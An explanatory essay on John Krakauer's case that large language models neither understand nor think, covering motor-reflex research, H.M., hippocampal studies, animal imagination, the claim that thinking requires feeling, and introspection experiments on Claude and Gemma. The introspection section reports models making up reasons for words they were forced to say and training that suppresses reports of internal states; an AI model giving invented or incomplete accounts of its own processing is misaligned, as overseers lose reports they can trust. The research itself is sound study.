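# John Krakauer's case against saying that large language models understand or think

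## Who Krakauer is and what he claims about language models

John Krakauer is a neurologist and neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University. He studies how people move, how they improve with practice, and how they recover movement after a stroke. Since 2026 he has also directed the Centre for Restorative Neurotechnology at the Champalimaud Foundation in Lisbon. In interviews since 2022, and in one co-authored paper, he has questioned whether large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, understand or think about what they write. He grants that they do impressive things, but argues that people also do many clever things without thinking, so a clever performance is weak evidence of thought. He also suspects that thinking involves feeling, and he cannot see how a computer would acquire feelings.

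A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In training, the network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. This repeats across an enormous body of text. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs again. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. They don't type in the rules of grammar or facts such as the capital of France. The model learns whatever it does of these because the numbers that encode them predict text well, and the dispute is over what else the model learned in the process.

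### From movement to thought

Much of Krakauer's research is about stroke rather than AI. In a 2024 podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 182*, he described his current work on hemiparesis, the weakness down one side of the body that a stroke often leaves. He wants to know exactly how a patient's reach for a coffee cup goes wrong and which nerve pathways account for it. A year earlier, he and his colleagues had reported that electrical stimulation of the spinal cord restored a good deal of lost function in two patients. He has also written a book on recovery after stroke, *Broken Movement*, and helped invent a rehabilitation game built around an animated dolphin.

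Patients were part of the reason Krakauer turned to the study of thinking. People with locked-in syndrome, he pointed out in the same interview, cannot move at all and yet can compose whole novels in their heads, an ability the motor system does not supply. The healthy motor system gave him the opposite case, since it solves hard problems all day while the person attends to something else. Krakauer, a specialist in movement, argues that thought is not a more complicated descendant of movement. In Santa Fe Institute's *John Krakauer Part 2*, an interview from 2022, he observed that this view reduces the reach of his own life's work, which is a reason to take him seriously but not evidence that he is right.

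His philosophy of neuroscience is similar. As lead author of the 2017 paper "Neuroscience Needs Behavior", he urged neuroscientists to work out what a behavior consists of before looking for the neurons behind it. Talking to Rutt in *EP 339 John Krakauer on Why Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, he contrasted the knee jerk with understanding a word such as "justice". A diagram of a few nerve fibers completely explains the knee jerk, but he doubts that any wiring diagram will ever explain understanding in the same satisfying way. He thinks psychology will have to keep its own level of explanation.

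### The other Krakauer, and the debate around 2022

John's younger brother David Krakauer is an evolutionary theorist and the president of the Santa Fe Institute, a center for complex systems research in New Mexico where John is an external professor. Both brothers talk about intelligence in public, and both have written about language models with Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the institute, so people often credit one with the other's work. Their views are close, but John told Brain Inspired that David looks for principles of intelligence that hold across species and is not "human centric", whereas John thinks human thought needs its own psychology.

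David gave his own view on whether language models understand in Nautilus' *Does GPT-4 Really Understand What We're Saying?* (2023). He allowed that GPT-4 understands in the sense that two people do when one asks for the spoon and the other passes it, because they have coordinated. He thought it probably lacked a more demanding kind of understanding, which a person shows by learning some calculus and then applying it to a problem nobody has yet described.

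David Krakauer also surveyed the field with Mitchell. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022; published in a journal in 2023) described an evenly divided research community. One camp argued from the models' performance, which matched or beat people's on standard tests of language understanding. The other held that a system trained only on words learns the form of language but not its meaning, because it can connect a word like "tickle" only to more words, while a person connects it to a sensation.

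The survey also gave an example of a misleading test. The benchmark presented a short argument and asked which of two statements fitted it. BERT, an early language model from Google, scored close to humans. Then a research group noticed that words like "not" helped give away the right answer. When the group rewrote the items to remove that clue, BERT did little better than guessing. Mitchell and David Krakauer worried that much larger models could find clues too subtle for any human tester to spot. They left open whether correlations on such a scale might amount to a new, nonhuman form of understanding.

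They cited a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers on whether a model trained only on text could ever, with enough data and computing power, understand language in "some non-trivial sense". Of 480 respondents, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. The question concerned what was possible in principle, and respondents had in mind systems far weaker than today's. Opinion has since shifted, at least in places. *Machine understanding*, a later review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, starts from the observation that language models appear to have some understanding of language. Mitchell still doubts that the models are deeply similar to people. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she explained why AI does not "think" or "reason" as humans do.

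### Five words and a bicycle

Much of John Krakauer's argument depends on five words that people use loosely in ordinary speech. He defines some of them explicitly, but readers have to infer the meanings of the others from his examples. Riding a bicycle can illustrate all five. The hosts of a podcast he appeared on used that example to explain his view.

Krakauer defines *intelligence*, in the broad sense, as flexible behavior that reaches a goal, whether or not anyone is aware of how (Santa Fe Institute, *Nature of Intelligence, Ep. 1*, 2024). By this definition, a rider who hits a patch of gravel and stays upright has behaved intelligently, even if the correction was over before the rider noticed the gravel.

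Krakauer has spent his career measuring *skill*, but the definition here is a reconstruction of what he means by it. Skill is the ability to do a task well, which improves with practice and which the person often cannot put into words. For example, a new bicycle rider wobbles less after a month, but most riders can't usefully explain how they improved.

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, his brother and Mitchell (2025) define *knowledge* as structured information, including facts and rules, that a system extracts from its surroundings. For a person, it is natural to add that they can state it, teach it and use it in more than one task. Someone who has never ridden a bicycle can have the knowledge "If the bicycle tips left, turn the wheel left", and by the paper's definition a language model can have it too.

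*Understanding* is a grasp of how or why something works that is good enough to explain it, apply it to new cases and act on it. This definition is again a reconstruction from several places. Krakauer likes an example he credits to physicist David Deutsch, in which an asteroid on course to hit the Earth misses because creatures there worked out how to push it aside. According to the joint paper, understanding also lets people pass on a solution in a few words where trial and error would take much longer. A cyclist who sees that steering into a fall brings the wheels back under the rider's weight can predict that a bicycle with locked handlebars will be nearly impossible to ride, though a skilled rider may not know this.

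His definition of *thinking* is the most unusual of the five, and entirely his own. He uses the word for deliberation in which people are conscious of their own computations, or, as he put it on the podcast, "feeling your computations". The rider who stops at a narrow plank over a ditch, pictures the front wheel on it, feels doubtful and gets off to walk has been thinking. A rider who crosses without deliberating may be just as intelligent, but hasn't been thinking in this sense.

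Krakauer's whole scheme draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who died in 2024 and whom Krakauer names as a strong influence. Dennett's phrase *competence without comprehension* means doing something well without grasping what one is doing or why. Krakauer agrees that such competence is extremely common, but he stresses that comprehension was a later addition that greatly widened the range of things humans could become competent at. In 2022 he said that a cat in Istanbul lives much like a cat in Boston, while a human can become a trapeze artist or a composer.

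Krakauer uses "intelligence" in two senses. On the podcast, he describes it as common and mostly thoughtless, something even a reflex can have. In the joint paper, he and his two co-authors reserve the word for something closer to understanding: the ability to solve many problems quickly and with little effort, using ideas that can be adapted to new uses. They end by calling intelligence "a property of understanding and only incidentally a matter of capability". A fast correction on gravel is intelligent only in the podcast's sense. The difference may come from his co-authors, but anyone who quotes Krakauer on whether machines are intelligent has to specify which sense he means.

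### What he has said, and when

Krakauer has made most of his case only in speech, and some of the transcripts are machine-made and garble names. He hedges his claims more than short summaries suggest.

In the 2022 Santa Fe Institute interview, recorded before ChatGPT's public release, Krakauer described the human ability to comprehend the universe as real and unexplained. He complained that people kept trying to diminish it, using language models among other means. He allowed that researchers at DeepMind or OpenAI might stumble on the answer, but he did not see it yet.

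By January 2024, language models had become famous, and Krakauer found them funny. He told the Brain Inspired podcast that researchers had spent decades looking for the roots of intelligence in worms, amoebas and reflexes, but the most impressive AI turned out to depend on "vast quantities of human thought in the form of language".

In September 2024, on the Santa Fe Institute podcast that Mitchell co-hosted, Krakauer gave his definition of thinking and applied it to machines. He said that if comprehension requires feeling, he did not see how anyone would build a complete artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human abilities. He added, "I don't want to sound dogmatic", and would not deny that a machine might solve many problems without comprehension. At the end of the episode, Mitchell said he seemed to think such a system was impossible even in principle, which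 is firmer than most of what he had said. She noted that most people in AI would disagree with that view.

The joint paper followed on 10 June 2025. It left out the earlier discussion of feeling and described what a scientist would have to find inside a language model before calling it intelligent. It concluded that nobody had found it yet.

By the time Rutt interviewed him in April 2026, Krakauer was arguing with language models for pleasure and found this useful in his research. He and a team were also writing a paper about the models' cognitive failings, and he was amused that Claude had offered strikingly plausible interpretations of the data for it. He was more tentative about consciousness than in 2024, and said only that some forms of intelligence may require it. Over these four years he came to concede much more about what the models can do, but he did not say that they had begun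 to understand.

Krakauer's planned book should set out the argument in full. In 2024 its subtitle was "thinking versus intelligence in animals, machines, and humans", and he admitted that the writing had taken longer than he expected. It has not appeared. In mid-November 2026, The Transmitter's profile *John W. Krakauer* still listed it as a work in progress for Princeton University Press.

### Three claims of different strength

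Three separate claims run through this record, and a reader can accept one without the others.

Krakauer's most modest claim is that intelligent behavior does not prove thought. If bodies do clever things that nobody thought about, then clever output from a machine does not show that the machine thought about it. Even if this claim is true, a language model might be thinking.

Krakauer's claim that a machine that cannot feel cannot deliberate is much bolder. If it holds, no test score could count against it, because feeling is not a matter of performance. The claim depends on his definition of thinking and on the premise that computers do not feel, so someone who rejects either need not accept it. He stated it as a conditional, and it should be read as one.

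The last claim is that emergent intelligence in language models is unproven. The joint paper distinguishes it from emergent capability, a new ability that rests on some compact description formed inside the network. Krakauer and his colleagues thought that language models had at best shown emergent capability. Emergent intelligence would mean that a model uses such descriptions generally, to solve many different problems with little effort. The claim is about the evidence as of 2025. Unlike the claim about feeling, it could soon turn out false if someone looked inside a model and found it using descriptions in this way.

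## What human and animal behavior shows about acting without thinking

People who press an elevator button contract a calf muscle before they start to raise their arm. Raising the arm shifts the body's center of gravity forward, and they would fall over without the early contraction. Hardly anyone knows they do this. On the Santa Fe Institute podcast in 2024, Krakauer said intelligent behavior of this kind had helped inspire his book.

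The calf muscle might just follow a fixed routine. The stretch reflex is a better example because experimenters can time it and change the circumstances. When something jolts a resting arm, the muscles respond in stages. The first response, which doctors test with a hammer, comes after 20 to 50 milliseconds, runs through the spinal cord and hardly varies. A voluntary response takes more than 100 milliseconds. The long-latency stretch reflex comes between the two, too early to be a decision, but it still changes with what the person is doing.

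David Marsden and colleagues showed in 1981 that a reflex can change with the task. Volunteers crouched while their left hand held a handle that could suddenly pull them off balance. Their right hand gripped either a table or a cup of tea. When the handle pulled, the muscle that straightens the right elbow switched on if the hand was on the table, which steadied the body. If the hand held the cup, the reflex reversed, which kept the tea from spilling. In 2012 Stephen Scott and colleagues found something similar by bumping people's arms as they reached for a target. If the target was a small circle, a reflex steered the hand back toward it. If it was a long bar, the reflex let the hand go with the bump, since the hand could still reach another part of the bar.

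Krakauer (2019), in *The intelligent reflex*, used both experiments to argue that a response can be flexible and goal-directed without being voluntary. That seems right, and for actions that are over in a tenth of a second, it is enough to establish his most modest claim, that intelligent behavior does not prove thought. Producing an essay or a mathematical proof is a much longer and more varied task, but Krakauer's work on skill partly connects such tasks to these brief actions.

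### What H.M. forgot

In 1953, surgeons removed part of the temporal lobe on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his severe epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison, whom scientists long knew only as H.M., forgot events within about ten minutes. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he watched his hand in a mirror. He improved over several days, though each day he said he had never done it before.

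Many neuroscientists concluded that the brain keeps skills and facts in separate systems, and that a person can learn a skill without retaining any facts about it. The philosopher Jason Stanley and Krakauer (2013) disagreed in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*. They thought the field had misread its most famous patient, H.M. Krakauer later told Kim (2021), in *Planning, knowledge, and motor skill*, that the original researchers had confused using knowledge with remembering having used it. H.M. listened to the instructions, knew there was a mirror, worked out a way to cope with it and then forgot that he had done so. In more recent mirror-drawing experiments, conscious strategy drives most of the improvement, which supports this reading.

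Stanley and Krakauer divided skill into two parts. One is motor acuity, the precision with which a person carries out a chosen movement. It may improve without any knowledge, much as people get better with practice at judging the slant of a line. The other is choosing the right movement, which requires knowing facts. For example, a tennis player has to know that a drop shot is a good idea when the opponent is behind the baseline. Skilled people can also make mistakes on purpose, as a clown does when he trips at the right moment, which suggests that they control the skill by reason. Stanley and Krakauer denied that H.M., who had amnesia, could acquire motor skills in this full sense. Krakauer told Kim that Federer or Nadal could not have learned tennis with H.M.'s amnesia.

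The weak point in Stanley and Krakauer's view is that they allowed that people may know a fact without being able to put it into words. This makes the view hard to test, because they could attribute any sensible shot to a fact the player can't state. Van Dijk and Bongers (2013), in *Knowledge and skill*, objected instead that to say skill depends on knowledge, one must first assume that the two are separate and that one has priority. Toner (2014), in *Knowledge of facts mediate "continuous improvement" in elite sport*, sided with Stanley and Krakauer, arguing that athletes keep using facts to maintain and improve their skills.

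### How deliberation becomes a reflex

By 2019 Krakauer had an account of how the two parts join. People start a new task by deliberating, often with instructions. As they practice, they turn the results into control policies, which are rules for choosing a motor command based on the goal and the current state of the body. They store these policies and retrieve them quickly instead of working them out again. Krakauer called the stored response an "intelligent reflex".

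Krakauer, for example, can type one of his ATM codes but can no longer recite it. He thinks chess is much the same. IQ correlates with skill among young players who are still learning, but it does not predict the rankings of masters, who rely on shortcuts they have built up over years. Experts still deliberate, though. A person who runs along the top of a wall decides where to go and leaves the balancing to reflexes.

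Some clever automatic responses are innate, such as a kitten's reaction to the first bird it sees, so they don't prove that anyone ever deliberated. But many others preserve the results of past thought. This suggests that the thought behind a language model's fluent answer may be real but took place in the people who wrote the training text. Krakauer came close to saying this when he remarked on how much human thought the models draw on. In his lecture slides *Intelligence*, he also argued that understanding lets a person build up a huge repertoire of intelligent reflexes in one lifetime, much faster than evolution or deep learning could.

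One problem with the comparison to reflexes is that reflexes are narrow. Krakauer credits comprehension with greatly widening the range of things humans can do. A language model can discuss tax law, Portuguese verbs and topology in one conversation, so by his own standard its range is some evidence of comprehension. He would have to reply that the range comes from the training text, which may be true but can't be shown by the motor experiments.

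### Houses, hotels and Pac-Man

Krakauer's favorite example of behavior that does require thought is an imagined walk through one's own house. People asked to close their eyes and start at the front door can report the turns and the paintings on the walls. He sees no way to explain this except by overt representation, in which a person holds something in mind and examines it in place of the thing itself. A shopper does the same when he sees a couch and realizes that it won't fit in his living room.

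To find his hotel room, by contrast, Krakauer gets out of the elevator, remembers a fire extinguisher and a few other landmarks, and arrives without ever picturing the corridor. He called this "much more mouse like" and agreed that people get by this way a lot of the time.

The house example shows that people can consult a stored layout, but it doesn't quite show that they look at a picture of it. People with aphantasia report having no mental images, yet a group of them described by Adam Zeman and colleagues in 2015 could still count the windows in their homes, which they attributed to knowledge or memory. Either these people use an overt representation without seeing anything, or the task does not need one.

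Krakauer uses Pac-Man to argue that similar behavior doesn't imply similar methods. Suppose an alien watches a player steer Pac-Man around a maze while ghosts chase him. The alien would see both sides pursue goals and might reasonably call both intelligent. But Krakauer told the Santa Fe Institute in 2022 that the player is anxious about losing and wonders what a watching friend will think, while the ghosts just run their algorithm. In the original 1980 game, that algorithm is very short. At a junction, a chasing ghost takes the exit that brings it nearest to a target square. The red ghost's target is Pac-Man's own position, and the pink ghost's is a few squares ahead of him, so the pink ghost seems to be planning an ambush. Krakauer thinks the player's method and the ghosts' have nothing in common, and that it would be "idiocy" to conclude from the chase that they are the same.

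Krakauer is right that similar behavior does not show a similar process. A language model may write what a thoughtful person would have written but get there in a completely different way. But the example does not show that a different process rules out understanding. A model multiplies matrices and a brain fires neurons, and more than one mechanism might produce understanding. The ghosts are a convincing case because anyone can read their program and see that it does little except compare distances, but nobody can read a language model that easily.

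The alien could also have learned more without opening the machine. If someone changed the rules halfway through and explained the change to both sides, the player would adapt and the ghosts would carry on as before. Similar behavior over a short stretch is weak evidence of a shared process, but the evidence gets much stronger if the similarity survives many such changes.

### An instruction and the hippocampus

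In the 2025 joint paper, Krakauer and colleagues prominently cite an experiment with hidden rule changes as proof that understanding has causal power. By their account, monkeys and humans can both learn a hidden context by trial and error, but a human who hears an explanation can form the same neural structure in minutes.

Hristos Courellis, Juri Minxha and colleagues published the human study as *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (2024). The volunteers were seventeen epilepsy patients in the hospital who already had electrodes in their brains to monitor their seizures. Courellis's doctoral thesis, *A Study on the Content, Format, and Implementation of Neural Representations* (2025), describes the task in detail. Patients saw one of four pictures at a time and pressed left or right, and a correct press earned them 25 cents or 5 cents. Every 15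 to 32 trials, all four correct answers flipped without warning. A patient who had grasped that there were two contexts could notice the switch from a single mistake and flip the other three answers at once, while one who had only memorized the answers had to relearn them one by one. The first answer to a different picture after that mistake therefore helped show whether the patient had grasped the two contexts.

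The researchers recorded 494 neurons in the hippocampus, a structure in the temporal lobe that H.M. had largely lost. The firing rates of all the neurons together give the coordinates of one point, with an axis for each neuron, so four pictures in two contexts give eight points. The researchers looked at whether a change of context shifts the activity in the same direction whichever picture is on the screen. For picture A, this shift is an arrow from its point in the first context to its point in the second, and picture B has its own arrow. If the cosine of the angle between the arrows is close to 1, they are nearly parallel, and a simple decoder that has learned to tell the contexts apart with picture A can also do so with picture B.

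In sessions where patients made the inference, the arrows were more parallel than expected by chance. In the other sessions the arrows were not, although those patients also answered well once they had relearned the pictures.

After the first session, the researchers took a break averaging about four minutes, explained the two contexts to everyone during it, and then ran a second session with new pictures. Five patients who had not made the inference in the first session made it in the second. The share of their hippocampal neurons that tracked the context rose from 8% (6 of 75) to 18% (17 of 93), and their arrows became about as parallel as those of three patients who had worked out the rule without help. Four other patients still failed to make the inference after the explanation, and their neurons showed no such change.

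This is good evidence that a few sentences can help reorganize activity in the hippocampus within minutes, provided the listener can use them. The joint paper makes the result sound clearer than it was. Every patient received the explanation, so there was no comparison group to show how much a second round of practice alone would have done. The three patients who needed no explanation found the rule by trial and error within a single session, and sessions lasted about 19 minutes on average.

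The comparison with monkeys is looser still, because it relies on a separate experiment with two animals. The human study's researchers noted in *The shape of our thoughts* that the monkey recordings came after extensive training, so the recordings could not show how the structure formed. Krakauer and his co-authors call the structures "identical", but Courellis lists differences. For example, brain activity represented context in all three areas examined in the monkeys, but in humans it did so strongly only in the hippocampus.

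The structure by itself also doesn't indicate understanding. In an abstract for the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019), Marcus Benna reported a similar geometry both in monkeys and in a simulated neural network trained with backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting a network's numbers. The five patients are special because they got the structure from an explanation. According to the joint paper, nobody had yet demonstrated this in a language model.

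### Language and thought in the brain

Krakauer rejects the idea that people think in language, even though the explanation came in words. He cites the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko, whose group's brain scans show that the areas that respond when people read or hear sentences are mostly inactive when they do arithmetic or solve logic problems. Independent evidence comes from stroke patients, some of whom have lost nearly all their language but can still do sums, play chess and reason about cause and effect.

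Krakauer goes further and says that people cannot use language without the thought behind it, so language is proof of a special human ability, not its source. The evidence for this is weaker than for the separation, because some people with intellectual disabilities speak fluently but reason poorly.

Fedorenko's findings make it easier to believe that a machine could be fluent without thinking, but they can't show whether a network trained on language has learned only language. The training text is full of worked sums, arguments and plans, and a network might learn reasoning from these even if the human brain handles reasoning outside its language areas.

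### Do other animals imagine?

Krakauer told Brain Inspired in January 2024 that there "isn't a shred of evidence yet" that any other species can do what people do when they imagine walking through their homes. He does not think the similarity between animal and human brains counts against this claim. He says that feathers that keep a bird warm look like feathers that let it fly, but flying is not a more advanced form of keeping warm.

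The case for animal imagination goes back to the psychologist Edward Tolman. According to the review *The hippocampus as a generative model*, Tolman proposed that rats have a "cognitive map" because rats that had explored a maze could take shortcuts and find new routes when the old ones were blocked. Rats also pause at junctions and look one way and then the other, a behavior called vicarious trial and error. Researchers have since recorded place cells, hippocampal neurons that each fire when the rat is in a particular location, during these pauses. Sometimes the cells for locations along the path ahead fire in sequence, as if the rat were trying out the path.

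Krakauer replies that a simpler, implicit algorithm can nearly always explain such data. He accepts that a rat's brain encodes the structure of a maze and uses it to choose a route. He does not accept that the rat therefore considers its options before it goes. One of the algorithms he has in mind is the successor representation, in which the animal stores, for each place, how often it can expect to visit every other place soon afterwards. The value of being in place *s* is then

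V(*s*) = Σ M(*s*, *s′*) × R(*s′*),

where M is the expected number of visits to place *s′*, with later visits counting for less, R is the reward there, and the sum runs over all places. If the food moves, the rat only has to change R and it has new values at once, with no imagining. But if someone blocks a corridor, M is out of date and the rat has to relearn it. So this algorithm explains a quick response to moved food much better than it explains Tolman's detours.

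His reply also accounts fairly well for the findings in *Neuronal Computation Underlying Inferential Reasoning in Humans and Mice*. Both species learned that a sound went with a visual cue and, separately, what the visual cue led to. When they later heard the sound and inferred the outcome correctly, their hippocampal activity reflected the missing visual cue. A chain of associations could produce this activity in a mouse, but it could also do so in a human, so Krakauer can't cite this kind of activity as unique to humans.

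*Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema* is a more awkward case for Krakauer. Rats that already had a map of which flavors signaled food in which places learned three to six new pairings after one session and a rest. The researchers concluded that the rats had linked the new flavors to the old map. That could happen without conscious imagining, but Krakauer had said in the same 2024 interview that he doesn't think animals have any model-based learning, in which a learner draws on an internal model of the world. The rats' quick learning is evidence against that stronger claim.

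The most difficult result for Krakauer had come out two months before the interview. Chongxi Lai and colleagues linked rats' hippocampal activity to a virtual-reality display, so that a rat could move through the scene only by activating the pattern for a place other than its current location. The rats reached goals this way. In a second task, they stayed where they were and moved an object to a goal, keeping up the right pattern for seconds at a time. The rats controlled this activity, so it is hard to dismiss as a by-product of preparing to move. Krakauer could still say that they had learned to produce a brain state that earns a reward, which does not require awareness of a remote place.

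Research on an ape has since supplied a little evidence as well. In 2026 Amalia Bastos and Christopher Krupenye, who works at Krakauer's university, reported their tests of Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned to communicate with symbols. An experimenter pretended to pour juice into two empty cups and then pretended to empty one of them. When asked where the juice was, Kanzi pointed to the other cup about two-thirds of the time, compared with the half expected from guessing. In another test he usually preferred real juice to pretend juice, so he had not just mistaken the pretend juice for real. The evidence is limited because Kanzi was one unusual animal who grew up among people, and he may have relied on the experimenter's gestures.

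Krakauer has an extra reason to reject the simpler algorithm for people, because they can tell him what they pictured. Rats can't, and every result above could have come out the same way if the rats had pictured nothing. If he relies on that point, no behavioral experiment will change his mind, and the question becomes whether thinking has to be felt.

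## The argument that thinking requires feeling

Krakauer's answer is that thinking does have to be felt. He made the case on the Santa Fe Institute podcast in September 2024, in the back-and-forth of an interview. Set out in order, it goes like this:

1. Thinking is a combination of computing and feeling.
2. It makes no sense to say that a computer feels.
3. So a computer will never think, in the sense of deliberating.

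The conclusion follows from the two premises, but Krakauer asserted it only *if* the first premise holds. He also moved between two versions of the second premise. The stronger is that the idea of a computer in pain is a "category error", like asking what color Tuesday is. The weaker is that he doesn't know what it would mean for a computer to be thirsty or jealous. The weaker version might reflect a limit of his imagination, and only the stronger one justifies the word "never".

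Mitchell dropped these hedges in summarizing Krakauer's view, saying that Krakauer seemed to think full artificial general intelligence (AGI) was impossible in principle. That conclusion also needs an extra premise, that a system has to deliberate to count as generally intelligent. People who define AGI by the tasks a system can do would reject that premise.

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, so that any material with the right organization could have it. In his January 2024 interview with Brain Inspired, Krakauer allowed that this might be true of fast, automatic processing, but suspected that slow deliberation might need consciousness and perhaps living tissue.

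### Pain, a joke and a death

Krakauer's usual example is pain. He told The Jim Rutt Show in 2026 that if someone sticks a pin in the foot of a patient with a severed spinal cord, the foot pulls away but the patient feels nothing. He thinks felt pain allows more flexible behavior than such a reflex does. The example shows that protective behavior doesn't prove feeling, so a robot that pulls its hand out of a flame may not feel pain. It is weaker evidence that feeling makes behavior flexible, because the injury cuts the foot off from memory and planning as well as from pain.

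He also asks what it would mean for a computer to understand a joke, and whether getting a joke is a matter of understanding it or laughing at it. Someone can understand a joke without laughing, for example when hearing it for the tenth time.

The third example came from the day of the recording, when a friend called Krakauer to say that his younger brother had been shot and killed in Baltimore. Krakauer was struck by how physical the friend's grief was and how much of it concerned the future, since the friend knew he would never see his brother again. Krakauer found it "slightly enraging" when people treated such things as a side computation that engineers would soon solve.

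It is a good reason not to be glib about feelings, but it shows that a feeling can depend on a thought, in this case a forecast about the rest of one's life. Krakauer's first premise requires thought to depend on feeling, yet a stranger who reads about the death can make the same forecast and feel very little.

### Dennett's different reasons

Krakauer cites Dennett's early essay "Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain" (1978) as an influence, with the caveat "if I understood his pain essay correctly". The title resembles Krakauer's second premise, but Dennett's reasons are quite different.

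Dennett argued that the everyday idea of pain is inconsistent. People believe that pain is awful by its nature, and also that nobody can be mistaken about being in pain. Yet some patients on morphine report that they still have the pain but no longer mind it. If they are right, pain need not be awful, and if they are wrong, people can be mistaken about it. Nobody can build a computer that fits an inconsistent description, but that is a problem with the description rather than with computers. Dennett expected science to replace the everyday idea with a better theory of pain. He thought that a robot built to that theory could be in pain, and that thoughtful people would not kick it.

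So Dennett rejected the view that Krakauer takes from him. Krakauer did wonder aloud whether Dennett would have reached the same conclusion, and the essay suggests that he would not have.

### Is the first premise a discovery?

Krakauer's first premise is his definition of thinking, not an experimental finding, so it can't be used to predict what a machine will be able to do. If someone defined cooking as preparing food while tasting it, factories would not count as cooking, but their soup might still be excellent.

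The definition also has odd results when applied to people. The mathematician Henri Poincaré reported that a major idea came to him as he stepped onto a bus, with his mind on something else. The brain activity that produced the idea was not thinking in Krakauer's sense. Krakauer can call it unconscious intelligence, but then he has to accept that people do some very creative work without thinking.

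The premise would be more than a definition if deliberation depended on something that feeling does. Krakauer leaned toward this view in 2026, when he said that some forms of intelligence may not appear without consciousness. Evidence could count for or against that claim. But if feeling contributes nothing to performance, a machine loses no ability by lacking it. Krakauer needs to identify a contribution that a mechanism without feeling couldn't make, and he hasn't yet done so.

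### The functionalist reply

A functionalist would say that the second premise contains no category error. On this view, pain is the state that results from damage, seizes attention, makes a creature protect itself and teaches it to avoid the cause. A machine with such a state would be in pain. This doesn't imply that today's language models are in pain, since they have no body to damage and may have no state that plays this role.

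The philosopher David Chalmers supported the reply with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with chips that send exactly the same signals. The person goes on behaving normally and complaining of headaches. Chalmers found it hard to believe that the feeling could fade along the way, because the person would then be badly wrong about their own feelings and unable to notice.

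One answer is that a chip can copy a neuron's signals without being alive. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness may depend on living processes such as metabolism. When Sean Carroll raised this view on the podcast Mindscape in August 2026, Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, admitted to "flailing". He was drawn to the idea that the rhythmic electrical waves in mammalian brains, which language models lack, might matter. Then he recalled that engineers have built artificial networks that compute with the timing of waves, so the waves seemed to him like just another way to store and send information.

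Two things Krakauer told The Jim Rutt Show make his own position harder to defend. He said that pain can't simply be the firing of C-fibers, a type of nerve fiber involved in pain, because the word "pain" means more than that. But if pain is more than the activity of a certain kind of nerve, he needs to explain why it should require living tissue. There may be a reason, but saying "I don't know what it would mean" doesn't provide one. He also said that no part of the brain feels pain, only the whole person. If a person can feel pain when no neuron does, the fact that no chip feels pain doesn't show that a machine can't.

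### Can a model detect its own states?

The podcast's hosts illustrated felt computation with the example of someone who is dismayed to realize that they don't know how to solve a math problem. Their dismay involves both registering that they are stuck and feeling bad about it. A machine might register that it is stuck without feeling bad.

A language model's answers about its inner life prove little, because the model has learned from people's descriptions of their own. Lindsey (2026) avoided this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by planting a state in the model and then asking about it. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, first released the study in October 2025.

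To find a pattern for "bread", for example, Lindsey asked Claude to talk about bread, recorded the activity in one layer of the network and subtracted the average activity for other words. Lindsey then told Claude that researchers might inject a thought, added the pattern to Claude's activity on some trials, and asked whether it detected one. For a detection to count, Claude had to say yes, name the concept, and report the injection before mentioning the word. If it had mentioned the word first, it could have worked out the answer by reading its own output.

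Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected concepts at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections also didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions, so its detections weren't just a general tendency to agree. In one failed trial, with "ocean" injected, Claude denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, just 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

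In another experiment, Lindsey forced Claude to answer with an irrelevant word and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Claude usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had planted the word's pattern in Claude's internal activity before the forced answer, Claude more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal activity. People also make up reasons. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked volunteers to choose the more attractive of two faces and secretly swapped the photographs. Most volunteers missed the swap, and many explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected.

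*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examined how open models detect injections. In Google's Gemma 3, some internal features respond to the injection and suppress others that otherwise make the model answer "no". The model acquired this ability in the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before that training, it reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. When the researchers disabled the activity pattern behind the assistant's refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Training a model to deny having thoughts may therefore make it report less than it can.

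The remaining dispute is over what it means for a model to detect an injection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) grants that models detect injections accurately but asks whether they represent their own state or merely react to an irregularity, as a smoke alarm reacts to smoke without representing that it has detected any. It also describes work by Lederman and Mahowald, who argued that models often register that something is odd and then guess a common word. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that answers contain information about which concept the researchers injected, but favors a simple explanation, that the injected pattern persists and later processing reads it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) describes experiments that changed the hidden states while keeping the visible text fixed. It goes further than the other two papers, concluding that the model processes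 information about its internal state and regulates how to report it before answering.

Some models, then, can sometimes report a fact about their own processing that they could not have learned from the text. If thinking required only that, they would partly meet the requirement. But Krakauer requires the processing to be felt, which these experiments can't test. Claude sometimes described an emotional reaction to an injection, but Lindsey had no way to check whether anything inside the model corresponded to the description, and made no claim about subjective experience.

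### Sripada's cognitive cousins

Sripada's main argument on Mindscape was that language models are our "cognitive cousins". He has developed it with Richard Lewis, a psychologist and linguist at Michigan, and it is directly relevant to Krakauer's division between fast and slow processing.

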